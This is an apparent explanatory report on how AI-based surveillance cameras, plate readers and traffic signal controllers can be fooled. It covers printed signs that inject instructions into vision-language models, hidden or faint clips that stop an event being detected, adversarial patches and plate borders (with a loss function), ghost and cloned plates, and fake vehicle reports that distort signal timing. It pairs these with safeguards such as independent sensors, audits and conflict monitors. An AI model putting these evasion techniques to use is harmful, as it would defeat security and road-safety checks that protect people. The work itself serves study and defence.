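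For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out, and filmed the scene for a few seconds with a phone on a tripod. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase. The physical results they report are mostly successful examples, and one of the classifiers was much harder to fool than the others. They used no surveillance footage. The attacker also needs a model similar to the target and a picture from the camera's position, which is easier to get if the camera is fixed, because its view hardly changes from day to day. The next section covers printed patterns that hide a person or a number plate from a specialised detector, which work on a similar principle.

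*FrameShield* (2025) reports that Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, two systems that use language models to spot unusual events, were highly susceptible to attacks on surveillance videos from the UCF-Crime and ShanghaiTech collections. The attack adjusted the pixels of the video over 1,000 steps of optimisation, so an intruder would first have to get into the camera network. None of the physical attacks described here used surveillance video, and none of the attacks, physical or digital, targeted a commercial security product.

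### Events that never reach the verdict

A model can also miss an event that nobody has disguised. In September 2026 Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, distinguished two ways in which this happens. Let H be the frames that show the event and S the frames that the software selects for the model. Omission means that the selection contains none of the event:

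S ∩ H = ∅.

In suppression, the selection does contain it, but the model's internal representation of the video is almost the same as for a harmless one.

Omission is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the software takes K evenly spaced frames from T seconds of video, the chance that at least one of them shows an event lasting e seconds is the smaller of 1 and

K × e / T.

Zhu and colleagues used 32 frames per video. Spread over an hour, these would be nearly two minutes apart, and a ten-second theft would have a 9 per cent chance of appearing in at least one. In a one-minute video, the theft would appear in about five frames. Some systems instead choose the frames that seem most relevant to the question, so an attacker could also manipulate that choice. If Ambient.ai's model processes every frame, as the company says, this kind of omission shouldn't affect it, but suppression still could.

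The researchers produced suppression by placing a small looping clip of violence, crime or sexual content in a corner of every frame, or by laying it faintly over the whole picture. A person would notice either at once. The models missed them partly because software merges neighbouring pieces of each image to fit a long video into the model's context, and small or faint details disappear. When the researchers removed this step in tests of two defences, detection rose from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent.

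They also tested 11 existing defences, which clean up the selected frames before the model processes them, on five open models. Every video had already fooled the undefended model, so the results measure how many failures each defence fixed, not how often models miss things in general. On average, the defences fixed 4.9 per cent of the omissions and 3.0 per cent of the suppressions. The choice of model explained about eight times as much of the variation as the choice of defence. The models recognised sexual content much more often than violence or crime, which security cameras are mainly meant to detect. A viewer often has to follow violence or crime over several moments to understand it.

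The experiment concerned people who upload edited videos to get past a content filter. A burglar can't normally insert a clip into a live feed, but can be quick and stay at the far edge of a wide view, where they appear small and faint. It is unclear whether that is enough to fool a commercial system.

### Clearing 226,000 alarms

The best-known figures for automatic clearing come from ServiceNow, a software company that used Ambient.ai's system at 13 American sites. In *AI-Powered Physical Security*, a post on Ambient.ai's own blog, Ashok (2025) reports that the system processed 240,831 alarms in the first half of 2025, passed 14,792 to people and cleared the other 94 per cent without human intervention. Ashok describes this as eliminating 94 per cent of false positives, which assumes that every cleared alarm was false, but doesn't report how many were real.

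High accuracy wouldn't settle that question. Ambient.ai estimates that about 95 per cent of door alarms need no human action, so a program that cleared every alarm without checking the video would be right about 95 per cent of the time, yet miss every alarm that did need action.

Even a careful model gets most of its accuracy score from harmless alarms, such as those caused by deliveries, colleagues holding doors and faulty latches. An intruder can choose a door, a time and clothes that make a break-in look like one of these. If 20 of the 226,039 cleared alarms were intrusions disguised this way, 99.99 per cent of the clearances would still be correct.

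Random audits have the same weakness. If an auditor checks n of N cleared alarms and m of them were real intrusions, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^m.

An audit of 1,000 alarms would have an 8.5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20 intrusions, and a 0.4 per cent chance of finding any particular one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 31,000 alarms. If 1,000 checks turn up nothing, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of clearances were wrong, but there could still be almost 680 missed intrusions. The auditor also has to watch the video, because if a break-in is disguised as a delivery, the model will describe a delivery.

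Published benchmarks can overstate how well a detector works in another way. They often report how likely it is to score a frame from an unusual event higher than a normal frame, and guessing would give 50 per cent. On UCF-Crime, three detectors based on vision-language models score 80 to 86 per cent. But *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) shows that more than 99 per cent of the pairs compared come from different videos, so a detector can do well by learning what sort of place tends to appear in crime footage. When both frames come from the same video, the scores fall to between 62 and 74 per cent. This comparison is closer to the task of a security camera, which films one place all day.

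Staged intrusions are a more direct test. The operator pays people to try to get past the system, tells them how it works and lets them use signs, lights and disguises. Such tests are expensive, and a small number proves little. If the system catches all 20 testers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

### Safeguards for monitoring

The operator should keep the original footage, not only the model's descriptions or the clips it flagged, so that a person can still discover missed events later. The footage should be in storage that the AI system can't alter. How long to keep it depends on how long a problem can stay hidden. Security Management describes fraudsters who fake a fall on a company's premises and wait until the company has deleted the footage before they claim compensation. An AI system could look for falls and save the video automatically, but if the company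 keeps only those clips, it loses the footage of any events the system missed. Longer storage also means keeping more video of people who have done nothing wrong, and it helps with investigation more than with prevention.

A second sensor can raise the alarm when the camera system fails, provided the model can't overrule it. Let s be the chance that a door sensor misses an intrusion, and a the chance that an attacker fools the model. If either can raise an alarm and neither can cancel the other's, and if they fail independently, both miss the intruder with probability

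s × a.

If the model reviews the sensor's alarms and can clear them, the intruder needs only one of the two to fail, and the probability becomes

s + a − (s × a).

In a hypothetical system, a sensor misses 2 per cent of intrusions and an attack fools the model 80 per cent of the time. If either the sensor or the model can raise an alarm, the system misses 1.6 per cent of intruders. If the model can dismiss the sensor's alarms, as in automatic clearing, the system misses 80.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the sensor alone. Ambient.ai uses the safer arrangement in another feature, which shows every open door on a screen and removes a door only when its own sensor detects that it has closed.

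Shrestha says Ambient.ai runs several models on the same video so that one can suggest a weapon and another can recognise a toy gun. That should reduce ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't add a second sensor, so the same sign or disguise could mislead several models at once. Ling and colleagues' signs worked on most of the models they tried.

Stateless review limits how long a successful attack lasts. A separate model judges each clip in an empty context, with a fixed question and without the first model's notes, so a sign that someone showed the camera at nine o'clock can't affect what the system reports at ten. But this model can miss threats that develop over time, such as a person without a badge following a colleague through a door, because detecting them requires information from the previous few seconds. It should therefore run alongside the model with memory, and either should be able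 to raise an alarm.

The strictest safeguard is to let the model add alarms but never cancel them. An intruder who fools the model is then no better off than if there were no model. But Ambient.ai's customers would lose most of what they pay for. Ashok's figure of 15,069 hours saved comes to four minutes for each cleared alarm, or the work of about 15 full-time staff over the half-year.

A cheaper option is to have the model rank alarms by urgency without deleting any. Another is to have people check every alarm from the few doors that protect the most, such as those to a server room, while the software clears the rest. An operator can also prevent alarms by repairing faulty equipment, which doesn't require trusting a model's judgement. Ambient.ai estimates that 34 per cent of access points on an average campus have a fault that keeps generating alarms, such as a door that no longer latches.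 The company also lists cameras that don't cover their assigned door as a common fault. If the video is missing or shows the wrong place, the software should keep the alarm, because a model shown an empty corridor will find nothing wrong.

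## Whether a specialised vision model is safer than a general one

A printed sign can mislead a surveillance camera when the model behind it both reads text and follows instructions. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier suggested avoiding this by giving the traffic camera a narrower model that only reads licence plates and so can't obey a sign. But people were hiding from narrow models long before chatbots were connected to cameras, and a general model doesn't reliably stop those older tricks.

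### How a plate reader works

*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) describes fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader that uses two small models. The first finds the plate in the camera image and returns a box around it with a confidence score. Software crops the image to that box and passes it to the second model, which has a fixed number of character slots. For each slot, it gives every character in its alphabet a probability, and the most likely characters form the plate number. In a working system, other software then looks up the number in a list of, for example, stolen cars or vehicles allowed in a bus lane.

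With seven slots and 37 symbols (the letters, the digits and a blank), the second model can produce 37⁷, or about 95 billion, different outputs. All are strings of characters, and none means "ignore this car". Nobody trained either model to follow instructions, so a sign's words could at most produce a wrong plate number. The reader also handles each image separately, so it has no conversation history for a sign's text to override.

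Text in the scene can still produce false data. In 2021 a bus lane camera in Bath read the word "knitter" on a pedestrian's sweater as the number plate KN19 TER, according to TransportXtra's *Bus lane camera's sweater PCN was not a stitch-up* (2021). The council sent the car's owners a penalty notice, although the photograph showed only a woman walking. Someone could cause the same mistake deliberately by printing another person's registration on a shirt.

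The software that uses a plate reader's output can also mistake data for a control value. Schneier (2019), in *License Plate "NULL"*, describes a Californian who chose the personalised plate NULL, a word that programmers use for a missing value. The system assigned him every ticket that had no plate number, $12,000 in all. A fixed output format therefore protects the reader but not every program that uses its output.

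### Plates that cameras misread

Drivers seldom need to understand AI to avoid plate cameras. Police Professional's *New police team to crack down on 'ghost' number plates* (2026) describes "ghost plates", which drivers cover with a transparent film that defeats the cameras. The College of Policing says infrared cameras don't read these plates correctly. A British parliamentary inquiry, summarised in Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Ghosts on the road*, found that as many as one in fifteen vehicles may carry modified, non-compliant plates. The country's cameras read plates about 90 million times a day.

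Cloned plates cause a different error, because the camera reads the number correctly but the number belongs to another car. A better vision model wouldn't help if it only read the plate. Reports of suspected cloning in Britain rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to BVRLA's *crackdown on illegal number plates*.

Ordinary misreads are also a risk. The American camera company Flock claims 99 per cent accuracy. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops*, points out that its system scans 20 billion vehicles a month, so even that rate would mean 200 million mistakes a month. Most of these misreads probably match nothing on a police list, but those that do can send officers after the wrong driver.

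Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested an attack on the models themselves. They printed a patterned poster and mounted it behind the licence plate, forming a border that covered none of the characters. A program designed the pattern by repeatedly adjusting its colours to lower the detector's confidence, stretch the detector's box over the border and make the second model output the wrong characters. The attack cost less than $100 and used 240 training photographs, and AI coding assistants wrote all the software.

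In physical tests, the border cut correct reads by 49 per cent overall and by 60 per cent in full sunlight. A second border, meant to make the reader output a specific false number, succeeded in 14 per cent of images. The false number differed from the true one by only two characters, so the result doesn't show that a driver could impersonate any car they liked.

At night with a camera flash, the first border backfired and raised correct reads by 35 per cent. The plate reflected the flash and stood out, while the border probably helped the detector find it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy didn't test infrared cameras, so the border may not work on the cameras that ghost plates are meant to defeat. They also had full access to the reader's models and designed the border for one car and one plate. They suggest that compressing and re-sharpening each image could remove many such patterns, and a person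 would notice that the border looks odd.

### Patches that hide a person

The border is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a vision model miss or misclassify an object. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the best-known early example for security cameras. The patch is about 40 centimetres square and is meant to hide a person who holds it in front of their body from YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time.

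YOLOv2 gives each possible box an "objectness" score, its estimate that the box contains an object. The researchers left the detector unchanged and had a program adjust the patch's pixels to minimise

L = L_obj + αL_nps + βL_tv.

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The program also rotated, resized and dimmed the patch at random, so that the final pattern would still work when printed and filmed.

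When the patch was added digitally to test images, the detector found 26 per cent of the people it had found in the original images. With a patch of random noise it found 87 per cent, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. Thys and colleagues also filmed people with a printed version and reported that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch worked poorly against a detector with a completely different design.

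A patch that hides someone in one frame may not hide them for several seconds. If it hid them 74 per cent of the time and each frame were independent, it would hide them in ten frames in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. But successive frames look alike, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in their April review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that tests on single frames therefore can't settle how serious an attack is.

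Camera systems often track a person by linking detections over time, so an attacker can benefit from making the tracker confuse two people even if it detects both. Many systems also combine ordinary and thermal cameras at night, and a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one. However, the review describes clothing designed to fool both, with heating that the wearer switches on when needed. The clothing could pass an inspection while the heating is off.

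Dela Cruz and colleagues list five stages of testing: digital images, printed patches, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most studies cover only the early stages. A defence that works for one camera or kind of patch often fails for another. The review recommends combining several partial checks, such as looking for sudden breaks in a person's track and for disagreement between the visible and thermal images.

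### General models wearing the same test

Researchers have only recently compared the two kinds of model on this older attack. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (October 2026) tested six detectors and five vision-language models, all small enough to run on a device near the camera. Three of the detectors recognise a fixed list of objects, and the other three, called open-vocabulary detectors, look for whatever a short text prompt names. The vision-language models had at most four billion parameters.

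The researchers trained a separate patch against each model, with full access to that model. They placed the patch digitally on the middle of a person's body, small enough to fit on a shirt and leave the head and limbs visible. The main test used 331 photographs, each showing one person, and the model had to draw a box around that person. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered.

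Covering someone's chest can spoil a detection even without a clever pattern. Liang and colleagues therefore first put a plain grey square in the same place and kept only the images, G, in which the model still found the person. Their conditional attack success rate is

cASR = (images in G where the patch makes the model fail) / (all images in G).

They divided the failures into three types:

- **Omission:** the model returns no box.
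- **Substitution:** it draws the box around the patch.
- **Displacement:** it draws a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

The table gives each rate as a percentage of the images in G. The last column shows results from the same test on street photographs taken from a moving vehicle, which the researchers hadn't used to train the patches.

| Model | Kind | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | cASR, street |
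|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed-list detector | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | Fixed-list detector | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed-list detector | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary detector | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| GDINO-Tiny | Open-vocabulary detector | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
| GDINO-Base | Open-vocabulary detector | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
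| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language model | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language model | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that general models can be as vulnerable as detectors, and the results for InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B support this. But MiniCPM-V 4.6 and LFM2.5-VL-3B had lower rates than all six detectors, and Qwen3-VL-2B had a lower rate than every detector except YOLO-World. The average rate was 31 per cent for the general models and 57 per cent for the detectors.

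The gap may partly reflect how the attack worked. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin their answer with a particular token before they give a box, so the patch could remove the box just by making that token unlikely. The other three write the coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch could move the box but rarely remove it. Liang and colleagues didn't try patches designed to move the box, but when they required a much closer match between the boxes, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20 to 96 per cent.

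The wording of the prompt also affected failure rates. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest failure rate in the main test, but it failed 43 per cent of the time when the prompt began with "Identify" instead of "Locate" and had other small wording changes. Other prompts lowered LFM2.5-VL-3B's failure rate from 14 to about 2 per cent. An operator who changes the prompt therefore needs to test the system again.

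Liang and colleagues regard omission as the least dangerous failure, because other software can detect that the model returned nothing, while a misplaced box looks like a correct one. That makes sense for a robot that needs to know where someone is standing. For a camera in a closed car park, an omission is worse than a misplaced box. The model normally returns no box there, so a missed person raises no alarm, while a box in the wrong place still brings a guard. By that measure, the three models that write coordinates as text look safest. But every test image contained a person, so the results don't show how often these models would report someone in an empty car park.

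On the street photographs, InternVL3-2B's omissions fell from 57 to 5 per cent and its displacements rose from 1 to 30 per cent. Even without a patch, it found only 28 per cent of the people in these photographs. An operator can't assume that a model will fail in the same way at a new site.

Nobody printed these patches, and real attackers seldom have full access to the model, so the rates don't predict how often a patterned shirt would work on a commercial camera. They show that replacing a detector with a general model doesn't necessarily remove the old weakness. The general model can also add a new one, physical prompt injection, in which it follows instructions written on something in view, such as a sign. If a patch worked 20 per cent of the time and a sign 50 per cent, and the two were independent, someone carrying both would get past the camera 60 per cent of the time.

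### Narrow models that respond to words

Some models that follow no instructions can still be misled by writing. CLIP, which many vision systems use as a component, matches images with text, and a handwritten label can make it classify an object as whatever the label says. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 per cent on average. A label reading "bin" might therefore affect a narrow classifier built on CLIP, although the classifier could not follow a written order to ignore the intruder.

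Plate readers are also becoming less specialised. *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes a dedicated reader that uses a language model to improve accuracy, and *Zenbo Patrol* (2025) describes a parking patrol robot that reads plates with GPT-4o. Conventional readers usually suit the plates of one place, while a general model can handle many formats. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (Parsa, Li and Kockelman, 2025) reports that a general model read 92 per cent of plates correctly in the researchers' own smartphone videos and 83 per cent in a public collection. A buyer who wants Schneier's protection should therefore ask whether any component follows instructions and whether the system can output anything other than a plate number.

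### What a general model can do that a detector can't

Before training a specialised vision model, developers have to choose each kind of event it will recognise and collect examples. A plate reader therefore can't report a fire, and a person detector can't tell a fight from a hug. A general model can search for a new kind of event as soon as an operator describes it in words. It can also describe what it detected, which a guard can check against the video.

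*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with four open models of up to eight billion parameters. Each model wrote a short description of each video segment, and a separate text classifier chose the label that best fitted the description. An operator could add a new event just by adding a label.

The models did fairly well at the simple task of telling videos of fights from videos of normal activity. They were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time, with false alarms on 8.5 to 24.5 per cent of normal material. They did much worse on UCF-Crime, which has 13 kinds of crime or accident as well as normal videos. With the categories listed in the prompt, accuracy was 27 to 35 per cent, even though a video counted as correct if the right label ranked first in even one segment.

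Giving the models worked examples had mixed effects. NVILA-8B's accuracy rose from 27 to 45 per cent, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 18 per cent. Gemma 3's accuracy fell slightly, and its false-alarm rate rose from 22 to 69 per cent. Even a 5 per cent rate would mean about 500 false alarms a day for a camera that runs all day, if each segment is 256 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second.

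Benschop and colleagues conclude that these models are "not yet reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance". The models are small and more than a year old, and larger current ones may well do better. But size alone may not fix one cause of the missed crimes. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that general models have a "strong normality bias" and tend to describe crimes as milder than they are, partly because their training data contains far more ordinary scenes than crimes. A guard who relied on such a description could dismiss a real assault.

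### Letting the detector decide what to record

In a combined design, a narrow detector controls what the system records and when it raises an alarm. A general model then writes a description of the saved clip, but it can't delete the clip, cancel the alarm or change the detector's settings. Some councils already use the detector part of this design. In City of Wolverhampton Council's bus lane scheme, plate cameras detect unauthorised vehicles and record the footage.

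The table compares this design with a system in which a general model decides what to keep.

| What happens at the camera | General model decides what to keep | Detector decides, general model describes |
|---|---|---|
| A sign tells the AI to ignore a car | The system may keep no record | The record exists, but the description may leave out the car |
| A printed border makes the plate unreadable | The model may still notice the car | The system may keep no record |
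| A car carries a cloned plate | The record names the wrong car | The record names the wrong car |
| Someone collapses beside the road | The model may report it | A plate reader keeps no record |

The combined design works in Schneier's example because the plate reader stores the plate number and the clip before the general model processes anything. A sign can therefore corrupt only the general model's description. The operator also has to show staff the original image, or a false description could still persuade them to dismiss the alarm.

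The design still fails when the detector misses an event. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a detector may trigger both recording and alerts, so a missed detection can suppress an alarm. The general model can't catch the missed event, because it never receives the clip. A person wearing an effective patch or a driver with a ghost plate therefore achieves what Schneier's sign was meant to achieve.

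An operator can reduce this risk by using a sensor in the road, which is simpler than either model, to trigger the recording. The sensor can count every vehicle, and the system can keep a clip whenever the count goes up but the reader returns no plate. On a road with 30,000 vehicles a day, up to 2,000 might have non-compliant plates if the parliamentary inquiry's highest estimate applied there. The system could store that many clips, although one person could not review them all.

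The count doesn't reveal a misread or cloned plate, because the reader still returns a number. The general model could help by comparing the car's make and model with the registration record. In Parsa and colleagues' tests, it identified both correctly only 61 to 67 per cent of the time, so a third or more of honest drivers could trigger a warning. The comparison is therefore better suited to checking cars already under suspicion than to screening all traffic. If the general model can add warnings but not remove records, the operator still has everything the plate reader saved, even when a sign fools the model.

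## Traffic signals and vehicles under false input

A plate-reading camera that makes a mistake creates a wrong record, but a traffic signal or driverless vehicle acts on its input within seconds, so false input can hold up traffic or cause a crash. A signal has few possible actions, and engineers can work out in advance which lights must never be green together. A vehicle has far more possible actions, and whether an action is dangerous depends on what is around the vehicle at that moment.

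### From detectors to a green light

A signal controller is a computer in a cabinet beside the junction. It gives green lights to one phase at a time. A phase is a set of movements that can safely run together, such as northbound and southbound traffic. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* describes two basic kinds of control, pre-timed and actuated. Every phase lasts a fixed time under pre-timed control, while actuated control bases the timing on detectors, such as wire loops under the road.

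When a vehicle waits at a red light, the detector places a "call" for that phase. Once the light is green, each additional vehicle extends the green. The phase ends when no vehicle has arrived for a set number of seconds, or when the green reaches its maximum length while other traffic is waiting.

Some newer systems also have vehicles report their own position and speed by radio. Researchers have trained signal controllers on such data by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, in this case for shorter queues and waits. The trained controller takes in the reported queues, picks a phase, holds it for several seconds and repeats.

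*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to control traffic signals. The system, HeraldLight, forecasts the queue for each phase up to 40 seconds ahead and puts the forecasts in a prompt. A small fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, outputs a phase and a green time, which ordinary software extracts and applies. A second, stronger model corrects bad outputs, and the corrections become training data for the first.

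Guo and colleagues ran all their tests in a simulator, using road layouts and traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. They report a 20 per cent cut in average travel time across all scenarios. In the five Jinan and Hangzhou scenarios, however, HeraldLight beat the best system without a language model by only 0.5 to 5.4 per cent, and vehicles waited longer at junctions in all five. The small model on its own gave incoherent, repetitive or rule-breaking answers 9.23 per cent of the time, and the full system did so 0.163 per cent of the time. At one decision every 20 seconds, the full system would still make about seven faulty decisions a day at each junction, even without an attacker.

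Guo and colleagues left deployment on real roads to future work. A language model may already control real traffic signals elsewhere. Traffic-R1, one of the models in the comparison, does so, its developers have reported.

### Vehicles that aren't there

An attacker can influence a signal controller with a false vehicle count, without giving it any instructions. In 2018 five researchers from the University of Michigan showed this with I-SIG, a system the US Department of Transportation had been trying out since 2016. It had been deployed in Palo Alto, California, and Anthem, Arizona.

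According to The Register's *Hackers create 'ghost' traffic jam to confound smart traffic systems*, the attack needed only one vehicle, which could be parked near the junction. The vehicle sent a false speed and location with its valid credentials. These prove only who sent a message, not whether it is true, so I-SIG planned for an arrival that would never happen. The attack worked 94 per cent of the time and raised average delay by 38.2 per cent. I-SIG had previously cut delay by 26.6 per cent. If both figures applied to the same traffic, delay under attack would be 0.734 × 1.382, or 1.01 times what it was before the city installed the system.

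Vehicles may in future also report other vehicles that their sensors detect, so one fake vehicle could report several more fake ones. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, trained a program to generate a fake vehicle and the false neighbours it reports. The attack raised average delay by 62.5 per cent when used against a signal controller that had also learned from data.

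Both attacks involved some skill. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, asked how much an attacker needs to know. They simulated a real junction in Cologne with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Every ten seconds, the controller picks one of eight signal phases based on the reported queue and waiting time in eight lanes. The attacker can only add vehicles to the reports for the two lanes of one approach.

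The main attacker watches that approach and the lights, trains a model to imitate the controller, and uses the model to choose the false counts. The table compares the average wait per vehicle under this attacker and others.

| Attacker's method | Up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds vehicles at random | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Imitates the controller, watching one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
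| Imitates the controller, with all the reports | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always reports the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the maximum did at least as much damage as the others. Full access to the controller's internals barely increased the damage when the attacker could only add vehicles on one approach. Hiding how a controller works is therefore a poor defence against this attack.

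Most of the harm fell on other drivers, though the attacker might be a driver who just wants to get home sooner. With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three approaches.

With fixed timing, which false input cannot affect, vehicles in the same simulation waited 38.9 seconds on average, longer than they did with the deceived controller. An operator who suspected an attack and switched to the fixed plan would therefore have made the delays worse. The average wait exceeded 38.9 seconds only when the attacker could change every reading, including those from other approaches, which raised it to about 56 seconds.

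The attack Saleh and colleagues describe requires the attacker to control the device that adds up the reports for an approach, or to transmit under several false identities. They suggest checking whether a reported queue grew faster than is physically possible. An operator could also compare the reports with readings from a loop detector in the road, which radio messages can't affect.

Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, found a similar weakness in simulations of four junctions in Minnesota, where false counts made learned controllers perform worse. They point out that engineers can calculate bounds on how badly a traditional actuated controller will perform when its data deteriorates, a guarantee that learned controllers lack.

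### What carries over to a language model

None of the controllers in these attacks was a language model. But HeraldLight also chooses phases from queue lengths, and a false queue length would enter its prompt as an ordinary number. Training a model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't help, because the false number contains no instruction. HeraldLight's second model wouldn't help much either, since it reviews each decision using the same prompt.

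Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to false numbers about traffic. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to predict where a car on a motorway would be over the next four seconds. Changing a single reported feature of the surrounding vehicles, such as their sideways speed, increased the error in predicted position by 29 per cent. A version that first wrote out its reasoning was less affected by the changes. The model predicted car movements and did not control signals, so the 29 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how much delay an attack on HeraldLight would cause.

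A language model could also make a traffic controller vulnerable to prompt injection, which the older controllers are not. Software fills HeraldLight's fixed prompt template with traffic data, so outsiders have no place to add their own text. If a city also fed in drivers' incident reports or descriptions of camera images, an attacker could try to inject instructions through them as well as falsify counts.

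### Why the other light stays red

Consider a junction with two phases, A for north–south traffic and B for east–west. Whatever controls it, the lights go through the same cycle:

```
A green → A yellow → all red → B green → B yellow → all red → A green
```

The model's only decision is when to end each green. Suppose engineers have set a minimum green of 10 seconds and a maximum of 50, with 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red. These are ordinary values. FHWA gives typical ranges of 7 to 15 seconds for the minimum and 40 to 60 for the maximum on a major road with a speed limit of up to 40 miles an hour. Yellow usually lasts 3 to 6 seconds. The all-red time is optional in some places, and agencies that use a standard value set it at 0.5 to 2 seconds.

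On level ground, a common formula for the last two is

yellow = t + v / 2a  and  all-red = (W + L) / v,

where t is a driver's reaction time, v the speed of approaching traffic, a the rate of braking, W the width of the junction and L the length of a vehicle. Engineers work these out beforehand. No live vehicle count appears in the formula, so a false count can't shorten the yellow.

Suppose an attacker reports a long queue on A that doesn't exist. A driver who arrives on B just as its light turns red has to wait through an all-red, A's green, A's yellow and another all-red. That takes 8 seconds plus the length of A's green. If the false report extends A's green from its minimum of 10 seconds to 50, the driver waits 58 seconds instead of 18. The attack lengthens the wait, but A's light still turns red before B's turns green.

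The total delay can grow much more than that. A learned controller that compares the queues might give A 50 seconds and B 10. The cycle would then last 72 seconds and repeat 50 times an hour. By FHWA's rule of thumb, clearing n waiting vehicles from a lane takes 3 + 2n seconds, so 10 seconds is enough for three. B can then serve about 150 vehicles an hour in each lane. If 300 arrive per lane each hour, each lane's queue grows by 150 vehicles an hour for as long as the attack lasts.

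Even then, the controller can't turn both lights green, because its list of choices contains A and B but not "both". False input can make it choose the wrong item, but every item on the list is safe. FHWA's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) explains that most American junctions use a standard structure that stops conflicting phases from running at the same time. The research systems follow the same principle. Saleh and colleagues' controller picks from conflict-free phases, and HeraldLight's model doesn't control yellow or all-red times.

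A wiring fault or a broken controller could still switch on both greens, and a separate device guards against this. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), from the regional planning council for Kansas City, describes the conflict monitor, a piece of hardware that overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash if it detects an unsafe condition. Newer cabinets have a more advanced version called a malfunction management unit, which, according to the U.S. Access Board, monitors conflict voltages and also communicates with the controller. In the two-phase junction, the monitor's basic rule is

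if A's green has power and B's green has power, flash.

The rule uses no information about traffic, so a false report can't affect it. It also stays manageable at larger junctions, because eight phases form only 28 pairs, and an engineer can decide for each pair whether the two may be green together.

Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, allows the monitor to start the flashing at any time, while a planned change to flashing has to happen at particular points in the cycle. Texas's manual, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction. The junction then keeps flashing until a technician has fixed the problem, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021). This protection slows traffic in the meantime.

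### Gaps in the limits

The maximum green timer starts only when there is a call for a conflicting phase, so an attacker who can hide the vehicles waiting on B from the detectors, instead of faking vehicles on A, might keep B's light red indefinitely. Engineers can prevent this with a setting called recall, which places a call for B in every cycle whether or not a detector senses anyone there.

False reports can also make a junction somewhat less safe without causing conflicting greens. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, the second edition of FHWA's guide, describes a stretch of road, about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds from the stop line, where some drivers brake and others keep going if the light turns yellow. On fast roads, detectors can extend the green until a vehicle has left this stretch, but this protection ends when the green reaches its maximum length. An attacker who keeps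 reporting nonexistent vehicles makes the green reach that maximum cycle after cycle, which could lead to more rear-end collisions. Stern and Kiani add that long delays may make drivers irritable and less predictable.

The conflict monitor checks the power to the lights, not what drivers see. Jefferson County notes that strong winds or accidents sometimes turn a signal head so that drivers on the wrong road can see it. The monitor would not detect this, because the voltages would still be normal.

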